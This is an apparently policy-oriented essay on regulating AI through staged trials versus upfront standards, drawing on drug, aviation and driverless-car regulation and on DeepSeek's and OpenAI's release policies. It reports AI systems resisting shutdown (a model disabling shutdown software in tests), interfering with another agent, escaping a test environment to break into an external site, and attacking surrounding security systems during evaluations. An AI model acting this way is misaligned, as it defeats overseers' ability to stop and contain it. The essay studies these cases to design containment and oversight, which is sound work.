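For cyber misuse, the table favours a provisional standard because most attacks are far smaller than a serious attack on a power grid, and because defenders want the same skills as attackers. A model that finds holes in software can help a company to close them. The provider of a hosted model can study its logs, block a new technique and tighten its rules within days. If the standard fixed the list of forbidden techniques for five years, attackers would soon use others. A standard-first approach is also plausible, because a government shouldn't plan to learn from a serious attack on a power grid, and a victim may never find out that the attacker used a model. The argument for a provisional standard depends on someone making the revisions, and it gets much weaker if models become able to cause widespread damage in a single attack.

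The answer "only through substitutes" is open to dispute for biological weapons, because researchers can ask novices to carry out harmless laboratory work, give half of them a model and compare the results. But such an experiment covers only part of what an attacker would have to do, and nobody can ethically run the rest. Poor results from novices are also weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist with one step. Sceptics fairly object that a standard set on this evidence may burden thousands of legitimate researchers to stop an attack that would never have happened. Since waiting for evidence from real use would mean waiting for an attack, the best answer is to keep the restriction narrow and let the provider vet scientists who need more access. A regulator should also pay for the experiments that could justify loosening the restriction, as the AEC's successors did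 with LOFT.

People disagree most about loss of control over agents, and the same data can support both sides. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model in October 2026. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to Geo.tv's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

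A follower of Wildavsky could find this encouraging, because the misbehaviour was common enough to measure, one plain sentence removed most of it, and the model did better than its predecessors in several other tests. A more cautious reader would say that 2% is a high rate for an agent that runs thousands of times a day, and that Fangcun itself warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests. Both percentages may be different in ordinary use.

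Both readings support more trials, but a trial of an agent that may resist shutdown depends on a shutdown mechanism that the agent can't reach. The trial can't provide the evidence that its own containment works, so somebody has to set a standard for the mechanism beforehand and try to break the mechanism to check that it meets the standard. The standard can be fairly simple, such as requiring a power switch or login outside every system the agent can alter. After that, staged trials are the best way to learn how agents behave. The table lists containment as "uncertain" because a sufficiently capable agent might get around a mechanism that held against its predecessors.

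For diffuse social effects, such as changes in work, friendship or what people believe, a small trial usually doesn't show what wide adoption would do. If ten firms use AI to sort job applications, applicants who dislike it can apply elsewhere, but if every firm does, a person whom the software undervalues may not find work at all. Still, the word "partly" under containment is defensible. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times from 2004, and economists later used the different dates to estimate that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. Nobody had planned this as an experiment, and the main study appeared in 2022, when Facebook had billions of users. A regulator could ask a company to launch an AI companion in some regions a year before others and collect the comparison data from the start. The comparison would miss effects that cross regional borders, but it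 would still be more reliable than a guess.

### Weights that nobody can take back

Several of these answers change once anyone can download the model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that anyone with enough computing power can then use it however they like, including for cyberattacks. The developer can't recall the model, so it can't run a limited public trial of open weights.

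Restricting who may download a model's weights gives less protection than it seems to. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. A hosted trial can stay limited to a hundred customers even if it goes wrong, but keeping a trial to a hundred downloads depends on every recipient securing the file indefinitely.

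The harm from an irreversible release of model weights can change over time. An old model may become less useful to hackers as software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. It can also become more useful, because people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model with extra training or better tools. A developer's tests on release day measure only what the model can do that day, with the methods its testers know.

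DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind some of the most popular downloadable models, has tried to write a release policy for this situation. On 3 December 2026 it published a twelve-page summary of how it manages systemic risk. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assesses downloads separately from its own website and programming interface. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it a tier.

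| Tier | The model's standing in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

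A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The company takes its approach to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). This is a standard-first policy, since analysis and tests have to establish whether the risk is acceptable before the public gets the model. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that at L2 the company must also consider a staged release. For weights, that can sensibly mean a hosted service first and a download later. The company can withdraw a hosted service but can't recall downloaded weights, so the most important approval decision comes immediately before the download.

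DeepSeek's policy is strongest on safeguards. A hosted model can have filters that inspect requests and answers, but the filters stay on the company's servers when someone downloads the weights. DeepSeek therefore says it tests models intended for download without them, and at L2 it gives priority to protections that still work after release. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the policy also distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is inclined to. That distinction is useful for a hosted service but offers little reassurance about a downloaded model, because a user can retrain the model to change its inclinations. Testing without filters is therefore only the minimum, and testers who want to know what a malicious user could do with the weights have to try retraining them too.

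The L1 tier relies on marginal risk. If a stronger model is already available to everyone, releasing a weaker one should add little danger, and withholding it would mostly deprive researchers and small companies. This is the best argument for open release, and it is right for most models. But DeepSeek's threshold for L1 rises whenever any developer in the world publishes a stronger model, even if that release was a mistake. A series of releases can therefore raise the accepted level of danger without anyone deciding that the new level is acceptable. DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could help if the committee acts on it.

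The models used for comparison may also have had little public safety testing. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only about 31 of them (3.6%). *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article that cites the count, also quotes DeepSeek as basing its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Expert judgement is a reasonable starting point, as it was for the reactor cooling limits, but the AEC could add 20% to an estimate of decay heat, and nobody has a comparable unit for how close a model is to enabling a biological attack. 程 lists the size of the safety margin among the matters still to be worked out.

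DeepSeek also decides whether it has met its own conditions. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. On 4 December, a day after publication, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. The company may have wanted to correct a mistake, so the removal alone doesn't prove that it dropped the policy. New laws increasingly rely on documents like this one to hold developers to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A regulator that relied on one would at least need its own dated copy and a rule against changing the conditions while a model is under review.

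Alibaba and Tencent have taken another approach by releasing advanced models with weaker offensive cyber skills. This resembles designing a gene drive that stops spreading on its own, because both change the hazard before release. If users can't cheaply restore the missing skills, a developer can worry much less about publishing the model. Testers can check this before release by trying to restore the skills themselves, and they should have a realistic budget for it.

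### One system, several orders

DeepSeek assigns its tiers area by area, so the same model could be L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. The developer of a hosted service can use a different order for each hazard. It could offer a coding agent to fifty companies to find out how the agent malfunctions, revise its defences against hackers every month, and refuse dangerous requests about viruses under a fixed standard from the first day. If one of these arrangements failed, the developer could restrict that use and leave the others running.

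Releasing a model for download allows no such separation, because every user gets every capability at once. The release therefore has to meet the strictest conditions set for any of the model's hazards. Two years of excellent results from the fifty companies would be good evidence that the agent writes reliable code, but would not justify publishing its weights if the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

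## Weighing delay against harm: a worked comparison

A regulator can use the answers to the six questions about a hazard to decide which order to favour, but not how much delay to accept for the sake of safety. For that, it needs at least rough estimates of both the delay and the safety gained.

A hypothetical AI agent would bring its users benefits worth $100 million a year for five years, until something better replaces it. There is a 10% chance that the agent has a hazardous flaw. If it does, general use will at some point cause a single loss, L, which the regulator subtracts from the benefits. Each year of delay permanently loses a year's benefit, and the regulator counts later years the same as earlier ones.

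### Three options for one agent

If the regulator lets everyone use the agent now, the benefits come to 5 × 100 = 500 and the expected loss is 10% of L. Deploying now is therefore worth 500 − 0.1L.

Alternatively, it could allow a one-year trial with 1% of the users, which yields a benefit of 1. Suppose a hazardous agent does 1% of its damage during the trial, so that the expected trial loss is 0.1 × 0.01L = 0.001L. The trial detects a hazard 80% of the time, so the regulator bans the agent in 8% of cases. In the other 92%, everyone uses the agent for the remaining four years, which adds 0.92 × 400 = 368. But the trial misses one hazardous agent in five, so there is still a 2% chance of losing L. Altogether, the trial is worth 369 − 0.021L.

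The third option is to spend the year writing a standard that halves the chance of harm. Nobody uses the agent in that year, so the option is worth 400 − 0.05L.

Compared with deploying now, the trial gives up 131 in benefits and avoids 0.079L in expected losses, so it is the better choice once L exceeds 131 ÷ 0.079, or about 1,660. The standard is never the best of the three, because it beats the trial only when L is below about 1,070, and deploying now is better than both in that range.

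That last result is fragile because it assumes the trial never fails a safe agent. If the trial wrongly failed one safe agent in ten, its value would fall by 0.9 × 0.1 × 400 = 36. The standard would then be the best option for losses between 2,000 and about 2,310.

A regulator could also write the standard while the trial runs. If the standard halved the hazards that the trial missed, the combination would be worth 369 − 0.011L, more than the trial alone at any L. Halving them is probably optimistic, since the people writing the standard may well overlook the same flaws that a year of real use didn't reveal.

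### When the trial can cause the whole loss

Suppose that use by 1% of users is enough to cause all of L. This could happen if, for example, the trial gave a model's weights to people who could leak them. A hazardous agent then does its full damage during the trial, before anyone detects the flaw, so the regulator gives up most of a year's benefit and gains no protection. The trial is worth 369 − 0.1L, which is 131 less than deploying now, however large L is. The standard still halves the risk, and it beats deploying now once L exceeds 2,000.

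| Option | Value | L = 1,000 | L = 2,000 | L = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 500 − 0.1L | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Contained trial | 369 − 0.021L | 348 | 327 | 264 |
| Uncontained trial | 369 − 0.1L | 269 | 169 | −131 |
| Standard first | 400 − 0.05L | 350 | 300 | 150 |

With L at 5,000, containment alone determines whether the trial is the best option or the worst. Most real trials are only partly contained. Suppose a hazardous agent does a share of its damage during the trial and, if the trial misses the flaw, does the rest later. At the same L, the trial beats the standard as long as that share is below about 30%. Containment therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but before the trial starts, the regulator needs a good reason to believe it will work.

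### The irreversibility effect

Economists have analysed a general version of this problem, using the development of wild land as their example. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) found that when development cannot be undone, an analyst who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue waiting. According to the OECD, the correction for this undervaluation applies only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present.

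The correction is called quasi-option value. Following Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, it is the difference between two ways of valuing the same delay:

Q = V(wait, then decide with the new information) − V(wait, then decide on today's information)

In the example, let L be 2,000 and suppose that a year of laboratory research would reveal for certain whether the agent is hazardous. An analyst who ignores the research values waiting at 400 − 200 = 200 and recommends deploying now, which is worth 300. But a regulator that uses the research will ban a hazardous agent, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 400 = 360. The difference, Q, is 160, which is enough to reverse the recommendation. If L were 1,000, deploying now would be worth 400, more than the 360 from waiting, and would still be right, which is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who never claimed that an irreversible step is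 always a mistake.

They assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Under dependent learning, people find out only by going ahead, as when an oil company has to drill to learn whether a field is worth exploiting. This strengthens the case for some development, but how much depends on how early in development the information comes. A small trial is attractive if a few wells would answer the question, but it has little advantage over going ahead in full if only near-complete development would answer it, as with aerosols in the stratosphere.

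Demonstration-first and standard-first regulators disagree largely about which kind of learning applies. Nuclear regulators used their test reactor in Idaho for independent learning, studying pipe breaks without a break at a power plant. Coleman's half a million cars would have provided dependent learning, which comes from the deployment itself. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental damage, because biologists can study a forest without felling it, but they insisted that this was an empirical question.

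Merger control is a harder case, because authorities learn a merger's effects only after it happens, and undoing it is costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator in that position should commit not to reopen its decision. Economists disagree about how general the irreversibility effect is. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to development. Much of the later literature suggested that it often fails when a decision-maker can choose how much to develop and benefits don't rise in proportion. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues instead that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but accepts that it can fail when people are very reluctant to trade consumption today for consumption later.

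### How fast to expand

The example has only one step, from 1% of users to all of them. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a gradual expansion across a whole economy. Each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. In the main version of the model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest, expand slowly and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

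The illustration assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

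In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when people misuse it and because, when the gains are growing quickly, a short delay gives up only a small part of the total. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, the result reverses and a faster-improving technology should spread faster.

Nobody should treat 40 or 60 years as a recommendation. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all such figures. They also assume that society learns at the same speed whether one sector adopts the technology or all of them do. Joshua Gans assumed the opposite in a 2024 paper. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), he found that learning through adoption can justify faster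 adoption when the adoption is reversible. Gans's assumption seems closer to the truth for the ordinary faults of software agents, which companies discover by using the agents. Acemoglu and Lensman's is safer for the risk that AI helps people make biological weapons.

### Approval or liability

A developer that bears only part of the harm its product causes will usually release it too early. A regulator can respond by making the developer pay for damage, ordering harmful products off the market or requiring approval before release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares these tools in a model where a firm pays for tests before launch and everyone keeps learning from the product's use afterwards.

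The ideal policy in Henry and colleagues' model has three thresholds, each a probability that the product is good. With invented figures, the regulator might approve a product at 90%, withdraw it if confidence later fell to 60%, and tell the firm to give up testing at 40%. At 75%, a product already on the market would stay there, but a new one would need more tests. The policy treats them differently because a product in use produces benefits and information, while a new one can still be tested without harming the public. The model doesn't let a product return from the market to testing, though a developer could easily withdraw a hosted agent and test it again.

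The firm decides how much to test, so the regulator must also keep it willing to pay for tests. Henry and colleagues find that the best way to do this depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. A vaccine, for example, protects many people who never buy it. For such products, they would remove liability and set the approval and withdrawal thresholds somewhat below the ideal, because otherwise the firm would stop testing too soon. When the firm captures most of the benefit, they would keep liability and set both thresholds at the ideal level. Commercial coding agents probably belong in the second group.

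They argue that real regulators tend to be lenient, citing Boeing's 737 MAX, which was certified 394 days after its first flight. That example may support their prediction about how regulators behave, but it is a poor argument for leniency.

In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. In the May 2026 version, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommend a mandatory test on a limited number of users, followed by approval or withdrawal depending on the results. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without liability.

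The new version depends on disagreement about harm. A developer who sincerely believes its product is harmless doesn't expect to pay damages, so the threat of liability won't slow it down enough. The regulator could tax predicted harm in advance, but to set the right tax it would need to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are in order to pay less. A cap on users works whatever the developer believes, and even when the damage would exceed what the developer could pay. Gans found in 2025 that a tax set in advance can achieve the best outcome, but in a model without these private beliefs.

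Guerreiro and colleagues' result is useful, but it depends partly on their assumptions. They judge every outcome by the regulator's own estimate of the danger, so if the developer is right and the regulator too fearful, the policy enforces the regulator's mistake. They also assume that harm during the test grows in proportion to the number of users, as in the contained trial of the worked example. When nobody can reverse the first release, they find that the regulator should simply allow or forbid it on present estimates.

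### Where the numbers run out

The example's result depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance of a hazard. If the chance were 1%, the trial would beat deploying now only when L exceeded about 12,900, and at 30% the threshold would be about 820. Experts disagree about AI risks by much more than that. The 80% detection rate is no easier to defend, since it depends on how often the flaw appears and how many users the trial has.

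A regulator can choose between these options without estimating the probability of a hazard. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) studies a regulator that expects others to judge its decision later and aims to keep its greatest possible regret small. Regret is the gap between the regulator's outcome and the best it could have achieved had it known the truth. With L at 2,000, the greatest expected regret is 1,500 for deploying now, 600 for the standard, 500 for a permanent ban and 339 for the contained trial, so this rule favours the trial. Once L exceeds about 2,770, it favours the ban whether the chance of a hazard is one in ten or one in a million, which is a serious drawback. Malladi similarly finds that such a regulator limits or delays approval even when it isn't waiting for new information.

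Losses without a known limit cause a different problem. Once L exceeds about 17,600, even the contained trial is worth less than a permanent ban, which is worth zero. If nobody knows whether L is 10,000 or ten million, the decision depends almost entirely on the 2% chance that a hazard gets through the trial, which is the figure the regulator is least able to measure. For human extinction, putting a price on L may not make sense. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in units of output, and they cite work by the economist Chad Jones in which the answer depends crucially on how much people dislike risk and whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can benefit them. The break-even figures can still help with smaller hazards, because a regulator may know that the worst plausible loss is well under 1,660 without knowing its exact size.

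Finally, the developer may know more than the regulator. Henry and colleagues assume that all test results are public, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that neither side knows the true risk at the start. But a developer that has watched its agent misuse keys in-house might privately put the chance of a hazard at 30%. Suppose the developer is right and L is 1,000. The regulator, still working with 10%, would choose immediate deployment, which is actually worth 200. If it had known the developer's estimate, it would have chosen the standard, which is worth 250. Seeing the developer's internal test results before choosing would therefore be worth up to 50 to the regulator, or half a year's benefit from the agent.

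## Designing the stages: exposure limits, gates and the power to stop

The contained trial in the worked comparison included 1% of the users, lasted a year and ended in a ban if it revealed a hazard. A real trial needs such terms in writing, because the people running it will be tempted to stretch them. A regulator should settle eight items before each stage begins.

| Item | What to write down | What tends to happen otherwise |
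|---|---|---|
| Exposure limit | Caps on users, permissions and running time, and the exact version of the product | The developer adds customers because things are going well |
| Evidence owed | Tests, logs and incident reports, and who produces them | The regulator receives a summary of the successes |
| Decision rule | Which results lead to expansion, a repeat or a stop | People pick the standard after seeing the results |
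| Decision-maker | A named official or body | Each party assumes that another has checked |
| Time limit | The date on which permission ends | The trial becomes permanent |
| Late decision | Whether the trial stops, continues or expands if the regulator misses its deadline | Whoever gains from delay causes it |
| Harm during the trial | Who compensates outsiders, and with what insurance | Victims bear the loss or sue |
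| Power to stop | Who can halt or reverse the trial, and how fast | Nobody acts until the lawyers agree |

Regulators of drugs, aircraft and driverless cars have filled in most of this list, often after an accident showed them what was missing.

### Drug trials and the studies that came late

The phases of a drug trial are largely a schedule of exposure limits. In Phase I, a company gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects. Phase II includes up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III often up to 3,000. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the company may sell the drug. Many cancer trials follow a simple rule for raising the dose. Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a serious reaction, the next three receive a higher one. If one does, three more receive the same dose. If two do, the doctors stop raising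 it.

A company may start testing a drug in people 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the decision is overdue. That makes sense, because the first trials expose only a few dozen closely watched volunteers, while approval opens the drug to the general public.

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object in time. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress responded with a law that gave the agency only 60 days to object to a new drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. She delayed it by repeatedly finding it incomplete, which restarted the clock, until doctors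 abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. But the law did not limit the number of people in a trial. While Kelsey was blocking sales, the company gave more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States.

Since 1992 the FDA has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses. The company shows an effect on a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, and promises a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of the 104 were past their planned completion date. Some delays are innocent, because patients who can already get the drug from their doctor are reluctant to join a trial that might give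 them a placebo. But that reluctance is predictable, which is a good reason to recruit patients before approval.

Permission can be hard to take back once it has been granted. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, found that it didn't work. The agency proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023. Congress has now allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and has simplified the withdrawal procedure.

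The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. A developer that already has permission gains little by finishing the research, so a regulator should collect as much of the evidence as it can before granting approval.

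### Rules for one aircraft

Early in the approval of a new aircraft design, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on the rules it must satisfy, known as its certification basis. The manufacturer's pilots fly the prototypes first, without paying passengers, and FAA pilots join the testing once the agency has reviewed the results. If the design has a novel feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA drafts special conditions for that design alone, invites comments, and adds the final conditions to the certification basis. An AI regulator could also use special conditions, which would let it deal with one unusual product without first finishing a standard for all products.

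The Boeing 787 was the first airliner to rely on large lithium-ion batteries, and in 2007 the FAA issued special conditions requiring, among other things, that the batteries not heat up uncontrollably. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days. Accident investigators concluded that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a short circuit inside a single cell in its safety assessment, and that the FAA had not noticed the omission.

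The FAA had written its requirement in advance and still missed the fault, but its power to stop flights worked. It grounded the American 787s on the day of the second failure, and other countries quickly did the same. Only 50 787s were in service worldwide, and airlines had other planes to fly. The 787s returned to service about three months later with a redesigned battery and a steel box around it.

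### California's driverless cars

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. It requires $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, and confines the cars to roads and conditions that the company has declared they can handle. The Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may carry passengers, and allows it to charge them for driverless rides only under a deployment permit.

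The decision rule has been the weak part, because the DMV relied heavily on the company's own certification that its cars were ready. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles at each step for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Mileage is easy to check, but a company can accumulate it on quiet roads.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, passed through every stage. In August 2023 the commission let it charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. In October another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said Cruise had misrepresented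 safety information and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this.

The suspension took effect at once, and Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. A regulator will find it easier to withdraw permission if it can send a company back one stage instead of closing it down. The process was weak on evidence because Cruise held the video.

Police and emergency officials in California can now intervene too. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can order cars to avoid an area, and the company must pass on the order within two minutes.

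A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 revealed a fault that a small fleet might never have shown. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote worker first. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and some cars blocked the road. A company that requires a person to confirm every deletion by its software agents could have the same problem. This step might work well with ten agents but fail with a thousand, because people would either fall behind or start approving everything.

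### Where approval fits frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The two strengthen each other, because the tests give the regulator grounds for its decision and the veto gives companies a reason to test properly. A drug company also gains from a good reputation with the regulator, because it will want later products approved. AI developers would probably feel that pressure even more, since they release new models every few months.

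But the drug regulator has advantages that an AI regulator would lack. A molecule stays the same after approval, while anyone with the right access can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. The company that deploys a model often didn't build it and may know too little about it to test it well. At PocketOS, for example, Cursor supplied the agent and Anthropic supplied the model. Drug law partly solves this problem by making the firm that submits the application, called the sponsor, responsible for it even if another firm discovered the drug. An AI regulator could make Cursor the sponsor of its agent and require it to get the necessary information from Anthropic.

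Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-defined risks perhaps the greatest obstacle. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable set of indicators for an AI catastrophe, and testers mostly try scenarios that someone has already imagined. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but the tests didn't assume a severe enough fall in house prices.

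Their other main worry is enforcement. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice it, but methods that need less computing power, or laboratories abroad, might escape detection. Developers also share little about their models, whereas banks file detailed reports every quarter and American agencies employ more than 60,000 people to examine them.

They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet but could develop. American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products from sale, and took most of a century to reach its present form. They acknowledge, however, that a severe AI accident might happen before regulators have finished learning.

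Their analysis is more discouraging for some hazards than for others. Approval regulation suits the ordinary faults of a software agent fairly well, because a regulator can define a fault such as an unauthorised deletion, count how often it happens and create the conditions that provoke it. It suits help with biological weapons badly, because the regulator would be approving a model based on indirect tests.

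### Gates before training and before deployment

*Certified Safe* proposes such a system anyway, modelled mainly on aircraft certification. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a high compute threshold. Before training starts, the developer would need a Training Authorization. To get one, it would describe the model, give a timetable and estimate how the model's capabilities will progress. The regulator would also verify the agreed safety and security measures.

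While training continues under monitoring, the regulator would write a Certification Basis, a list of the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer would run these experiments after training. If the regulator found that the model complied, it would issue a deployment card with the conditions of use and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

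This is an unusual mix of the two orders, because the requirements come before the final tests but after the first results from training. The regulator could therefore add a requirement for a capability that nobody had expected. However, the developer would know more about the model than the regulator when they drew up the two documents together, and might steer the list towards experiments it expected to pass. A list can also contain the right requirement while the test for it leaves out the failure that matters, as happened with the 787's batteries. *Certified Safe* names five major unsolved challenges, including the list of requirements, the reliability of the experiments and the risk that a developer might use an unapproved model inside its own company.

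The proposal supports its choice of model by citing only two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010. That figure is out of date, because 67 people died in January 2025 when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington. Even before then, it overstated how well certification worked, because it excluded the two crashes of the FAA-certified 737 MAX, which happened abroad.

The gate before training is still the proposal's best idea. Most schemes focus on public release, but a model can do damage while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

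### Three releases by OpenAI

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, the strongest, to about 20 partners. The US government had approved each partner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to voluntarily submit new models for review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report relayed in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

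OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. Twenty trusted partners could help with the second question but hardly with the first, because they were among the people least likely to misuse the model. OpenAI relied on hired testers and automated attacks to answer the first question, and it could have used both without any customers.

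The company gave no end date or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept Sol limited to its first 20 customers. TechSpot found it unclear how the administration decided who was eligible. Quartz (2026) reported that the public release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

The limit also covered only customers. Within days of the public release, Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped from OpenAI's own test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had reduced both models' usual refusals of hacking requests for the tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. An exposure limit that covers only customers does not address this kind of accident, so a stage plan also has to limit what a model can reach during the developer's own tests.

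OpenAI had decided more in advance for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a Critical level of hacking ability and requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches it. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it slowed the model's development until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September it had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

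The threshold was public and it delayed a valuable product, so this gate had some effect. The decision to open it is harder to assess. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI named no score that Astra had to reach, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have stopped the release. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

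OpenAI opened access to Astra in steps. A small group of testers could use its advanced hacking capabilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. Other paying customers were to get the model with stricter limits, while users on the free and cheapest plans got no access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also built in a way to stop individual tasks. When a monitor flags that Astra may be exceeding its authority, it can end a task that another program has started, but in ChatGPT it may only ask the user to review the action. User review is a decent check on a model that has strayed, but it would do little to stop a user who intended the harm.

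GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws, followed on 5 November. OpenAI offered it to some customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack testing, and promised to include all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The tier's entry conditions, including identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, were already in place. The tiers also affect what users can do. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in one test of attacks on remote systems, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them even with Blue access.

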